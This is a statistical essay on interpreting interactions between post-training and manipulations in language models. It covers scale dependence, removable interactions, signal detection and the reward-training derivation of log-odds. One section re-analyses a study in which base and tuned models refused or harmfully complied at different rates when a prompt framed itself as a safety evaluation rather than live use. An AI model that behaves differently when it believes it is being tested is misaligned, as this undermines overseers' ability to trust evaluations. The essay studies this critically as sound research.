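In psychology, *repetition priming* means that people respond faster or more accurately to a word they have recently encountered. Ren and Wang (2026) looked for this effect in 15 models in *Automatic or Controlled?*. The models came from five families and had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They included seven base models, the tuned versions of those seven, and the tuned Phi-4.

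In the first experiment, the models classified 182 nouns as "living" or "nonliving". Each noun appeared four times, separated by a *lag* of 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words, and the earlier answers stayed in the prompt. The outcome was the log-probability margin, log P(correct) − log P(incorrect), and priming was the change in that margin since the word's first appearance. In the second experiment, the models filled gaps in sentences that only weakly suggested the missing word, with 21 target words and lags of 1, 3 and 7. The outcome was the log-probability of the target word.

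By a noun's fourth appearance, the margin had risen by between 5.04 and 6.89 in the base models, while the change in the tuned models ranged from a rise of 3.80 to a fall of 4.14. Priming is a response effect, so subtracting a base model's priming from its tuned version's directly measures the interaction between training and repetition. The difference is negative in all seven pairs, from −1.4 in the smallest Qwen2.5 to −9.5 in the largest, which means the tuned models gained less from repetition. The second experiment also found less priming in every tuned version.

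Ren and Wang make a more ambitious claim about lag, the number of intervening words. They argue that priming in base models is "automatic" and does not fade with lag, while in tuned models it is "controlled" and does fade, as it did in the response times of 40 human participants. They fitted a separate regression for each model, with the number of appearances and the lag as predictors. The table gives the lag slopes, the change in the outcome for each additional word.

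| Model | Experiment 1: base | Tuned | Difference | Experiment 2: base | Tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.02 | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.01 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.01 | −0.21 | −0.20 | −0.02 | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| LLaMA3-8B | −0.03 | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.02 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
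| Mistral-7B | −0.01 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.03 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Gemma2-2B | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.11 | −0.10 |

Ren and Wang base much of their argument on counts of significant slopes. After a correction for multiple tests, none of the seven base models had a significant lag slope in either experiment, while five of the eight tuned models did in the first and six in the second. Inferring a difference from these counts alone would be the error that Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe. But Ren and Wang also fitted an *omnibus model*, a single regression for all the models, and tested the interaction between model type and lag. It was −0.26 in the first experiment (standard error 0.04) and −0.13 in the second (standard error 0.03), with p below 0.001 in both. This interaction is the b3 for a difference of slopes, and it supports the claim that lag matters more in tuned models.

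The first estimate is puzzling because the average lag slope in the first experiment is about −0.02 for the base models and −0.19 for the tuned ones, a gap of −0.17 rather than −0.26. In the second experiment, the gap matches the omnibus estimate. The discrepancy could come from how the number of appearances is coded. The omnibus model also lets the effect of lag vary with this number, so its type-by-lag coefficient is the gap when the number is coded as zero, and Ren and Wang do not state whether they centred it. The standard errors may also be too small, because the omnibus model lets individual models differ in their overall level but not in their lag slopes.

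The separate regressions allow a rough test of the difference between the two slopes in each pair, because each slope's standard error can be recovered from its t value (the slope divided by its standard error). If the two slopes are treated as independent, five of the seven differences are significant at the 5% level in each experiment, and all 14 differences are negative. The direction of the interaction is therefore well supported for these models, although four of the seven pairs belong to one family.

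Ren and Wang ran no equivalence test, so their results don't establish that base models have no lag effect. In the first experiment, the 90% confidence interval for Gemma2's base model extends down to about −0.09 per word, the slope they count as decay in the smallest tuned Qwen2.5. All seven base models would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10, but that margin is too wide to separate them from the tuned models with the shallowest slopes. The second experiment gives better support, because every base model would pass with a margin of 0.08 and every tuned model's estimated slope is steeper than that. However, all seven base slopes in that experiment are slightly negative, which suggests a small decay.

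In another test, Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers in the prompt with dots. Priming in six of the seven base models fell steadily as the lag grew, by 18 to 26% between the shortest and longest lags. Like the earlier evidence, this result fits a difference of degree at least as well as it fits two distinct kinds of processing.

They also repeated the first experiment with three wordings of the instruction to check whether the result depended on the prompt. The lag slopes of the base LLaMA3 stayed between −0.04 and +0.01, and those of the tuned version between −0.32 and −0.27. The interaction between wording, model type and lag was not significant (p = 0.33). This doesn't prove that wording had no effect, but any effect was small compared with the gap between the models, which was at least 0.23 whichever wordings one compares. However, the check covers only one pair of models. The tuned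 model also received every wording inside its chat template, so it is unclear whether the template or the new weights made it more sensitive to lag.

Ren and Wang's explanation of what happens inside the models again relies partly on counts of significant results. Attention to a word's earlier appearances correlated significantly with priming in base models but not in tuned ones. They take this as a sign that tuned models retrieve the earlier word without using it in the same way. They report no test of the difference between those correlations, and a change in spread could also produce a difference. In another test, they swapped the answer labels partway through, and priming remained significant in three of the seven base models and none of the eight tuned ones. Three models picked at random from the 15 would all be base models about 8% of the time.

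Ren and Wang got much clearer evidence by disabling the ten attention heads whose attention to earlier appearances best predicted priming. This cut priming by 62% in the base LLaMA3 (from 6.89 to 2.62) but by only 4% in the tuned version (from 2.05 to 1.97). Disabling ten random heads left priming at 6.12 in the base model and 2.01 in the tuned one. The Qwen2.5-7B pair showed a similar contrast, with the targeted heads accounting for losses of 67% and 7%.

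## How the measurement scale creates, removes or reverses an interaction

The sign of an interaction can depend on the outcome's measurement scale. Suppose a user's opinion raises agreement from 2% to 6% in a base model and from 40% to 55% in its tuned version.

| Scale | Base model's response effect | Tuned model's response effect | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +4 | +15 | Tuned |
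| Log-odds | +1.14 | +0.61 | Base |
| Ratio of agreement rates | 3.0 | 1.4 | Base |
| Ratio of disagreement rates | 0.96 | 0.75 | Tuned |

Post-training nearly quadrupled the response to the opinion in percentage points but nearly halved it in log-odds. The ratio of agreement rates and the ratio of disagreement rates also lead to opposite conclusions, although the two rates always add up to 100%. All four rows are correct, so when a paper reports only one, the choice of scale determines the direction of its finding.

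### Floors and ceilings

The same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. A small change in log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1−p) times that amount. This factor is 0.02 at 2% and 0.25 at 50%, so the same small change moves a probability of 50% about 13 times as far in percentage points. If the opinion had raised the tuned model's log-odds by 1.14, as it did the base model's, the tuned model's agreement would have gone from 40% to 68%. The interaction would then have been 24 percentage points in probability and zero in log-odds. Post-training often shifts the average rate a long way, and that shift alone can produce an interaction in percentage points.

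Some limits come from the measuring instrument rather than the behavior being measured. A judge that rates responses from 0 to 2 can't score anything above 2, and in Maczan's study of self-reference the tuned models already averaged 1.90 in the chat template. When Rohrer and Arslan simulated two groups with identical slopes, capping the outcome was enough to produce an interaction. They recommend a regression that treats a top score as "this value or higher". The limits of a probability don't need this correction, because a model that agrees 98% of the time can in fact increase its agreement by only two percentage points.

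Scale dependence also arises far from any limit. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100-kilometer drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only 14.

An interaction with a very small p-value on one scale can be absent on another. *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) simulates two variables that have purely additive effects on the logarithm of an outcome. With 1,000 observations, a regression on the logarithm gives an interaction of −0.02 (p = 0.57), while a regression on the outcome gives 7.4, which is 11 standard errors from zero. More data would make the second result even more significant.

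### Memory experiments and their unseen scale

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) illustrates this problem in psychology with an imagined experiment that tests memory after 5 and 20 seconds in two conditions. Recall falls further in one condition, but this may not mean that people forget faster there, because the researcher cares about the quality of the stored information, which the probability of a correct answer measures only indirectly.

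Loftus drew four curves that might relate the quality of information to the number of correct answers, all of them rising. A straight line and one bent curve preserved the interaction. A second bent curve removed it, and a third reversed it, so that people forgot more slowly in the condition with the larger drop in recall. A researcher who knows only that the curve rises cannot tell which conclusion is right.

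Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction *removable* if some order-preserving change of scale makes it disappear. They checked whether psychologists had learned about this problem three decades later. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they read mentioned it. They also showed graphs of made-up results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, and only four recognized the removable interaction. In the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, they found 66 significant interactions with four cells, and four of these were not removable. They had to classify 31 of the 66 by eye because the articles did not report the necessary tests.

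### The rule for four cells

Take B0, B1, T0 and T1 as in the first section (base and tuned output, without and with the manipulation), and let g be any order-preserving change of scale. The interaction disappears if

g(T1) − g(T0) = g(B1) − g(B0), or equivalently g(T1) + g(B0) = g(T0) + g(B1).

Suppose the manipulation raises the output of both models and tuning raises the output in both conditions. Then B0 is the lowest value, T1 is the highest, and the other two lie between them. If g replaces the values with their ranks, 0 to 3, the left side becomes 3 + 0 and the right side 1 + 2, so the interaction is gone. If the two middle values are equal, the ranks 0, 1, 1 and 2 work. The same argument holds, with the labels swapped, if the manipulation or the tuning lowers the output throughout. Some choice of g can therefore remove an interaction whenever the manipulation shifts the output in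 the same direction in both models and tuning shifts it in the same direction in both conditions.

The opening example meets both requirements. So does case B from the first section, where the base model's agreement rate rose from 20% to 30% and the tuned model's rose from 50% to 75%. The interaction is positive in both percentage points (15) and log-odds (0.56). But both rates rose by a factor of 1.5, so the interaction is zero on the logarithm of the rate.

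If the manipulation raises the base model's output and lowers the tuned model's, g(B1) − g(B0) is positive and g(T1) − g(T0) is negative on every scale, so no change of scale can make them equal. This pattern is called a *crossover*. If the base model instead goes from 30% to 60% and the tuned model from 40% to 50%, the tuned model's response is smaller on every scale because its range lies inside the base model's. Loftus counts this as a crossover too, because tuning raised the output in one condition and lowered it in the other, so the lines cross when the manipulation is on the horizontal axis.

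An interaction falls between the two kinds when the manipulation affects one model and has exactly zero effect on the other. Formally, no scale removes such an interaction. But a significance test cannot prove that an effect is exactly zero, especially for a model near a floor, so Wagenmakers and colleagues class this interaction as borderline.

Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, restate the rule in terms of size: an interaction is removable if half of it is smaller than both the average shift and the average response effect. The 11-point interaction in the opening example is removable because half of it is 5.5 points, while the average response effect is 9.5 and the average shift is 43.5. They also show that the smallest of the three effects is always the one that a change of scale can remove or reverse, and that it need not be the interaction.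 If tuning raises the output by 15 points in one condition and lowers it by 10 in the other, the average shift is +2.5 points, and another scale can make it negative.

The rule suggests choosing items on which the base and tuned models give the answer equally often without the manipulation. If the manipulation then moves both models in the same direction, the one that moves further has the larger response on every scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend this kind of matching for memory experiments. The starting rates should come from separate runs, because rates that match partly by luck will drift apart when researchers measure them again. The result applies only to the matched items, which may be a small and unusual part of the test.

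### Several tables, one scale

When a study has more than four cells, one change of scale has to remove the interaction everywhere, which is much harder. Suppose an opinion has these effects on two topics:

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 20% to 30% | 40% to 60% |
| Topic 2 | 18% to 32% | 45% to 55% |

A change of scale can remove either interaction, but not both. Removing the first requires the distance from 20 to 30 to equal the distance from 40 to 60. Removing the second requires the distance from 18 to 32 to equal the distance from 45 to 55. Both cannot hold, because the range from 18 to 32 contains the range from 20 to 30, while the range from 45 to 55 lies inside the range from 40 to 60. On every scale, then, at least one of the topics has an interaction, though the data alone do not determine which.

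A study with three training stages and three conditions allows another check, which Loftus takes from measurement theory. The agreement rates below are his numbers with new labels.

| | Weak endorsement | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Final model | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Agreement rises along every row and down every column, so any four cells from two rows and two columns pass the rule for removability. If one scale removed all the interactions, every cell would be the sum of a value for its stage and a value for its endorsement. The final model with medium endorsement (70%) exceeds the fine-tuned model with strong endorsement (65%), so

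final + medium > fine-tuned + strong.

The fine-tuned model with weak endorsement (45%) exceeds the base model with medium endorsement (35%), so

fine-tuned + weak > base + medium.

If we add the two lines and cancel the terms that appear on both sides, we get final + weak > base + strong. In the table, the final/weak cell is 50% and the base/strong cell is 55%, which is the opposite order, so no scale removes the interaction. Measurement theorists call this check *double cancellation*.

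A removable interaction can still be real. If a base model goes from 20% to 21% and its tuned version from 50% to 90%, the rule classes the interaction as removable. But a scale that removes it must treat the one-point rise from 20% as equal to the forty-point rise from 50%, and few people would have a reason to use such a scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest trying several plausible transformations, which for a proportion include log-odds and d'. An interaction that keeps its sign on all of them deserves more confidence, although it could still disappear or reverse on a scale that nobody tried.

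### Points or log-odds

Researchers disagree about which scale should count. Many of them fit a *logistic regression*, which has the same form as the interaction model but predicts log-odds, and they take its coefficient b3 as the interaction. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, object that the outcome of interest is the probability. Let F(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) turn log-odds into a probability. The interaction is then

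F(b0 + b1 + b2 + b3) − F(b0 + b1) − F(b0 + b2) + F(b0),

which is the difference of differences in probability. In the opening example b3 is −0.53, while this formula gives +11 points. It can also give a large interaction when b3 is zero. Norton and colleagues cite a review by Ai and Norton of 13 economics journals, which found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 with interaction terms in nonlinear models. None of them interpreted the coefficient correctly by this standard.

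Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, argues for using the coefficient to answer theoretical questions. He separates *mechanical* interactions, which come from the bend in the curve, from *conceptual* ones, in which one variable really changes the influence of another. Suppose a school texts parents when a student misses homework, and a researcher asks whether this helps strong students less. If the question is how many students get an A, the ceiling is real because strong students would have got an A anyway, so the probability scale is right. If the grade is only a proxy for student involvement, the ceiling hides any gain among strong students, and Simonsohn would use the coefficient.

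His argument assumes that the logistic curve is the correct link between involvement and grades. Rohrer and Arslan point out that psychologists hardly ever state this assumption when they interpret such coefficients. Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that a single correct scale exists, since the unseen process may depend nonlinearly on something more basic. For language models, the case for log-odds is somewhat stronger. The log-odds between "A" and "B" as the next token are the difference between two scores that the network computes before converting them to probabilities, and the theory of preference training gives another reason to use log-odds. The first reason applies only to probabilities read from the network, not to the share of free-text responses that a judge labels as refusals.

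Rohrer and Arslan advise choosing the scale to suit the question, and show that the choice can change a decision. In their simulated company, a mentoring program lowers the share of employees who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The reduction is larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote workers in log-odds (1.46 against 0.59). A company that wants to keep as many people as possible this year should mentor the on-site staff. If it expects the high on-site quit rate to end with the pandemic that caused it, the log-odds are a better guide to where mentoring will help later.

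In a sycophancy study, likewise, a developer who wants to know how many more users will receive a flattering answer needs the effect in percentage points. A researcher needs log-odds to test whether post-training gave the user's opinion more weight against the model's own leaning, or to predict the effect on questions with a different starting rate. Rohrer and Arslan recommend reporting results on every scale readers might reasonably want, which adds only one column for a design with four cells.

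A paper that reports log-odds should state whether it averaged across items before or after converting rates to log-odds. Suppose one item starts at 10% and another at 90%, and a manipulation raises each by 1 in log-odds. Their average rate goes from 50% to 60%, a rise of 0.39 in log-odds. Averaging items with very different rates before converting therefore makes a response effect look smaller in log-odds, and the size of this reduction can differ between a base model and its tuned version.

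### Refusals under an evaluation framing

The study by Burnat and Davidson, which the first section used to show an interaction in percentage points, also contains apparent crossovers. Their 20 items ranged from harmful requests and attempts to get around safety rules to ambiguous and harmless questions. With two wordings of each item, three framings and seven responses per prompt, they collected 840 responses per model, or 280 for each framing. The main judge, a Qwen2.5 model, saw each request and response but not the framing. It sorted the responses into refusals, harmful compliance, off-topic text and text that continued the prompt as if filling in a template.

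| | Evaluation | Live | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, base OLMo-3 | 25.7% | 36.4% | 25.7% |
| Refusal, tuned OLMo-3 | 59.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| Harmful compliance, base | 26.1% | 20.4% | 19.6% |
| Harmful compliance, tuned | 3.6% | 7.1% | 6.4% |

These rates are enough to compute every interaction on both scales.

| Comparison | Base, points | Tuned, points | Interaction, points | Interaction, log-odds |
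|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, evaluation minus live | −10.7 | +4.3 | +15.0 | +0.68 |
| Refusal, evaluation minus neutral | 0.0 | +11.8 | +11.8 | +0.48 |
| Refusal, live minus neutral | +10.7 | +7.5 | −3.2 | −0.20 |
| Harmful compliance, evaluation minus live | +5.7 | −3.6 | −9.3 | −1.05 |
| Harmful compliance, evaluation minus neutral | +6.4 | −2.9 | −9.3 | −0.98 |
| Harmful compliance, live minus neutral | +0.7 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.07 |

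Each interaction has the same sign in percentage points as in log-odds, but the ranking of the interactions by size changes. Between the evaluation and live framings, the interaction for refusals is larger than the one for harmful compliance in percentage points (15.0 against 9.3) but smaller in log-odds (0.68 against 1.05). Harmful compliance is rare in the tuned model, so halving it from 7.1% to 3.6% is a small change in percentage points but a large one in log-odds. Whether post-training changed the effect of framing more for refusals or for harmful compliance therefore depends on the scale.

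Burnat and Davidson get similar figures from their regressions. They also checked the comparison of evaluation and neutral framings by resampling the items and by fitting a Bayesian model with a separate baseline for each item. For refusals, resampling raises the p-value of the 0.48 interaction from 0.050 to 0.062. The Bayesian model estimates the interaction at 0.67 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.94), probably higher partly because it doesn't pool items with different refusal rates. For harmful compliance, the interaction of −0.99 has a p-value of 0.025 in the regression and 0.18 with resampling, although it was negative in 99.5% of the resamples.

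### Are the crossovers established?

In three rows of the table, the effects have opposite signs in the base and tuned models. If those signs are correct, no change of scale could remove or reverse the interactions. But random error could produce opposite signs when the true effects have the same direction. A claim of a crossover therefore needs evidence for the direction of both effects, and it is only as strong as the weaker of the two results.

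| Evaluation minus live | Base, item-by-item test | Tuned, item-by-item test | Base, regression | Tuned, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | p = 0.011 | p = 0.141 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.199 |
| Harmful compliance | p = 0.055 | p = 0.024 | p = 0.031 | p = 0.175 |

For refusals, the base model's effect is well supported but the tuned model's is not. The evidence for a crossover is stronger for harmful compliance, but neither method gives a p-value below 0.05 for both models. These p-values are two-sided. Because a crossover is a claim about direction, a researcher could defend using one-sided values, which are half as large. Harmful compliance would then pass the item-by-item test (0.028 for the model with weaker evidence) but still fail the regression (0.088), and refusals would fail both.

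The evidence for harmful compliance in the tuned model also comes from very few items. The evaluation framing lowered harmful compliance on six items and left the other 14 unchanged, and one item accounted for 29 of the model's 48 harmful responses across the three framings. Twenty items are too few to show that the pattern holds for harmful requests in general.

For refusals under the evaluation and live framings, the interaction is better supported than the crossover. The regression estimates of the framing effect, in log-odds, are −0.51 for the base model and +0.18 for the tuned model, a difference of 0.69. If the estimates are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.20. This is probably too small, because assuming independence also gives 0.20 for the evaluation and neutral framings, where Burnat and Davidson's joint regression gives 0.25. Even with 0.25, the difference would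 be 2.8 standard errors from zero. So post-training very likely changed the effect of framing in log-odds, but it is unclear whether the evaluation framing makes the tuned model refuse more than the live framing does or makes almost no difference.

The row for evaluation and neutral framings is a borderline case. The base model refused 72 of 280 times under each framing, so the estimated effect of framing is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to +0.26 in log-odds, or roughly five percentage points either way. If the true effect is slightly positive, the interaction is removable.

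Burnat and Davidson also tested four tuned models from the Mistral, Phi and Llama families. Like the base OLMo-3, all four refused less under the evaluation framing than under the live one, in their case by 7 to 20 points. OLMo-3's pattern is therefore not a general result of instruction tuning. Without results from the base versions of these four models, nobody can tell how post-training changed them. The evaluation framing also mentions both safety and testing ("internal safety evaluation"), so a model could be reacting to either.

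### A second judge

Burnat and Davidson's second judge, the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B, has no label for refusals, so it can check only the results on harmful compliance. It flagged 38 of the tuned model's responses as unsafe under the evaluation framing and 45 under the live one, compared with the first judge's 10 and 20. The difference between the framings shrank only from −3.6 to −2.5 in percentage points, but from −0.73 to −0.20 in log-odds, because a similar gap in percentage points is smaller in log-odds at the second judge's higher rates.

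The interaction between post-training and framing shrank from about −1.06 to −0.36 in log-odds (p = 0.16). The framing effect still appears to have opposite signs in the base and tuned models, but the evidence for a difference is now weak. The judges' agreement on the base model's responses was 0.04, barely above chance, so what counts as harmful compliance in that model depends almost entirely on the judge. Llama-Guard also flagged some refusals as unsafe because they named the dangerous thing the model declined to help with.

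Some of the measured rise in refusals may be a rise in blank output, and no change of scale can separate the two. About half of the tuned model's responses to the more harmful items were empty, and the first judge was instructed to count an empty response as a refusal. The second judge labelled 45% of empty responses unsafe, apparently because of the request, and Burnat and Davidson then overrode those labels.

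## Telling a changed response from a moved threshold or sharper answers

Post-training can affect all of a model's answers in ways that produce an interaction with almost any manipulation a researcher tests. In a *threshold shift*, the model becomes more likely to give one particular answer to every input. In *sharpening*, all its log-odds grow by the same factor, so it becomes more confident about everything. Neither effect means that the model now treats the tested manipulation differently from others, and a suitable measurement can detect both.

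### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Suppose a base model and its tuned version judge whether statements are true. The base model answers "true" to 69% of the true statements and 31% of the false ones. The tuned model answers "true" to 93% of the true statements and 69% of the false ones. The gap between the two rates falls from 38 to 24 points, but the tuned model may be just as good at telling true from false and only more willing to answer "true".

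Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these explanations. It assumes that every input provides some amount of evidence and that the observer answers "true" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows one bell curve for true statements and another for false ones. The sensitivity d' is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, and the *criterion* c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the formulas for two curves of equal width:

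d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The hit rate H is the share of true statements that get the answer "true", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false statements that get that answer. The function z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it, so z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(93%) is about 1.5.

| | H | F | Gap, points | Gap, log-odds | d' | c |
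|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69% | 31% | 38 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Tuned model | 93% | 69% | 24 | 1.79 | 0.98 | −0.99 |

When the threshold moved by one standard deviation and the sensitivity stayed the same, the gap in log-odds changed little, because the logistic and normal distributions have similar shapes. A model that is additive in log-odds therefore approximately describes a pure threshold shift.

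If researchers can read a model's log-odds directly, they don't need to rely on its threshold. Laubrock ranked texts by their log-odds and computed the *AUC*, the probability that a random text from one class ranks above a random text from the other. The formula d' = √2 · z(AUC) converts the AUC into a sensitivity. Adding a constant to all the log-odds doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change this d'.

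The simple formula for d' can mislead when one bell curve is wider than the other. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested how well the probability a model gives to its own answer separates right from wrong answers to trivia questions. This evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. In the tuned Llama-3-8B, lowering the threshold enough to raise z(F) by 1 raised z(H) by only 0.63, so the threshold shift alone would lower the simple d' by 0.37.

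Whether post-training changed Llama-3-8B's sensitivity in Cacioli's study depends on the measure and the sampling settings. Using a sensitivity measure that allows for unequal widths, Cacioli found 1.45 for the base model and 1.39 for the tuned one, with criteria of −1.92 and −2.40. This fits the view that instruction tuning mainly moves the threshold. Two other results do not fit that view. The AUC was 0.836 in the base model and 0.773 in the tuned one, with confidence intervals that do not overlap, and at the lowest sampling temperature the tuned model had the higher sensitivity, 1.43 against 1.03.

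Dong and colleagues show more directly that fine-tuning can move a threshold by itself. They asked models whether using a certain tool would be wise, for instance a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule gave each question an evidence score u from −3 to 3 for how much closer the tool would bring things to normal. They then fitted

log-odds of "yes" = a · (u − τ)

The slope a is the sensitivity, and τ is the score at which the model outputs "yes" half the time. The difference in slope between two versions of a model is the interaction b3 from the regression with a graded manipulation.

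They fine-tuned four chat models in two ways. The first method trained a model to imitate a copy of itself whose internal states they had pushed toward "yes". The second trained it on correct answers. In Qwen3-8B, the first method moved τ from +2.33 to −2.11 but did not significantly change a, which went from 0.47 to 0.55. The second moved τ to −0.02 and raised a to 1.09. Accuracy rose from 60% to 64% with the first method and to 78% with the second. Equivalence tests limited the first method's effect on a to ±0.12 in two of the four models, but were inconclusive for the other two, including Qwen3-8B.

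A moved threshold may reflect a preference for an answer word, such as "yes". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), most of the shift changed sign, so the training had mainly made the models more inclined to say "yes". Asking each question in both directions separates this preference from a real readiness to use the tool.

### Sharpening and how to test for it

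Sharpening, combined with a threshold shift m, has the form

tuned log-odds = k · base log-odds + m

A response effect is a difference between two log-odds, so m cancels and the tuned model's effect is k times the base model's. The interaction is therefore (k − 1) times the base model's effect, which is nonzero for every manipulation that changes the base model's log-odds. The larger response to pressure in De Marez and colleagues' tuned models seems to have come mostly from this scaling.

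Sharpening can make a response look stronger or weaker in percentage points, depending on the starting rate. With k = 3 and m = 0, a rise from 45% to 55% becomes a rise from 35% to 65%, but a rise from 20% to 30% becomes one from 2% to 7%.

Sampling temperature has the same effect on single-token answers. The software divides the network's scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a temperature of 1/3 triples all the log-odds. A model with k = 3 and m = 0 answers like its base model at that temperature. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) notes that if a model always picks the most likely token, changing the temperature never changes the text it writes. Sharpening without a threshold shift therefore cannot change single-token answers chosen this way.

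Sharpening multiplies every effect by the same positive factor k, so researchers can test for it by applying several unrelated manipulations and dividing the tuned model's response effect by the base model's for each one. Suppose a user's opinion moves the base model by 0.5 in log-odds and the tuned model by 3.0, a ratio of 6. If adding a worked example and reordering the options also give ratios of about 6, sharpening explains all three results. If those two ratios are about 3, the opinion's effect on the tuned model is twice what sharpening would produce. Two kinds of endorsement would make a poor test, because post-training could change deference to both. Ratios are also unstable when the base model's effect is close to zero. A negative ratio rules out sharpening, because a positive k cannot reverse an effect.

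Another approach is to raise the tuned model's temperature until its log-odds are as spread out as the base model's, and then compare the response effects. This works for one-token answers, but in longer text temperature also changes which tokens come next, which changes the answer itself. In Cacioli's study, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 lowered the base Llama's accuracy from 59.2% to 33.6%, while the AUC rose.

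How d' is computed matters here too. Suppose a base model has log-odds of +0.8 for every true statement and −0.8 for every false one. If it samples its answers, it answers "true" for 69% of true statements and 31% of false ones, and d' is about 1. Sharpening the answers by doubling the log-odds changes the rates to 83% and 17% and raises d' to 1.9. But the statements still rank in the same order, so a d' based on the AUC of the log-odds stays the same. Threshold shifts change neither version of d'.

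Social scientists face a related problem when they compare logistic regressions between groups. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (Gotthardt and Steglich, 2026) explains that the coefficients also depend on how much variation the regression leaves unexplained, so comparing them directly between models or data sets is usually inappropriate. A variable can therefore have different coefficients in two groups even if its underlying influence is the same in both.

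Ignoring differences between items can also hide sharpening in language models. For example, suppose the items' base log-odds average zero, with a standard deviation of 2, and an opinion adds 1 to each. Sharpening with k = 3 raises the standard deviation to 6 and the opinion's effect to 3. A logistic regression that pools the sampled answers without accounting for item differences would estimate the effect at about 0.6 in the base model and 0.8 in the tuned one, a ratio of 1.3 instead of 3. Giving each item its own baseline, or reading its log-odds directly, avoids this problem.

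Researchers disagree about how much of reinforcement learning's effect is sharpening, which means concentrating probability on answers the base model already favored. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) recounts that base models can overtake their tuned versions when both get many attempts at a problem, which suggests sharpening. Other work finds that long training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Shen, Li and colleagues (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026) trained small models on chess, where they could check every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also raised the probability of correct moves that had been nearly absent, along with some wrong ones.

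*Steepest Paths First* uses a test that also applies outside chess. It measures how each response's gain in log-probability relates to its probability in the base model and to whether it is correct. Under pure sharpening, the gain depends only on the base probability. The most informative cases are pairs of responses in which the base model favored the wrong one. If the correct response gains more in over half of these pairs, sharpening alone cannot explain the change.

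### Why log-odds are a natural scale for "no interaction"

The theory of reward training gives a reason to measure interactions in log-odds. Let p0(y|x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x before this training, p(y|x) the probability afterwards, and r(x, y) the reward. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) states the usual objective, which for each prompt is to maximize

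average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p0)

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible model is

p*(y|x) = p0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r and put the result into the objective, which becomes β · log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p*). Only the second term depends on p, and it is largest when p equals p*.

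For two answers A and B to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

log [p*(A|x)/p*(B|x)] = log [p0(A|x)/p0(B|x)] + [r(x, A) − r(x, B)]/β

Training therefore adds the reward gap between the two answers, divided by β, to their log-odds. If x0 is the prompt without a user's opinion and x1 the prompt with it, the interaction is the gap at x1 minus the gap at x0, divided by β. It is zero if the opinion doesn't change the gap. This holds for a reward for correct answers, because the right answer has the same advantage whatever the user believes, but not for a reward learned from people who like agreement.

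A reward that doesn't depend on the opinion can still create an interaction when agreement is measured in percentage points. Suppose β is 0.1 and agreeing earns 0.3 more reward than disagreeing, with or without an opinion in the prompt. Training then adds 3 to the log-odds of agreeing in both conditions. An opinion that raised agreement from 2% to 6% before training raises it from 29% to 56% afterwards.

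Sharpening and reward can also occur together. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) separates them by raising the old probabilities to a power α and then applying a reward. The new log-odds are α times the old log-odds, plus the reward gap divided by β. Because α alone can produce a nonzero interaction in log-odds, the test with several manipulations is still necessary.

The derivation covers only part of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates examples, with no reward and usually no KL penalty, so nothing implies that training adds a constant to the log-odds. When reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned model, as it often does, p0 describes that model rather than the base model.

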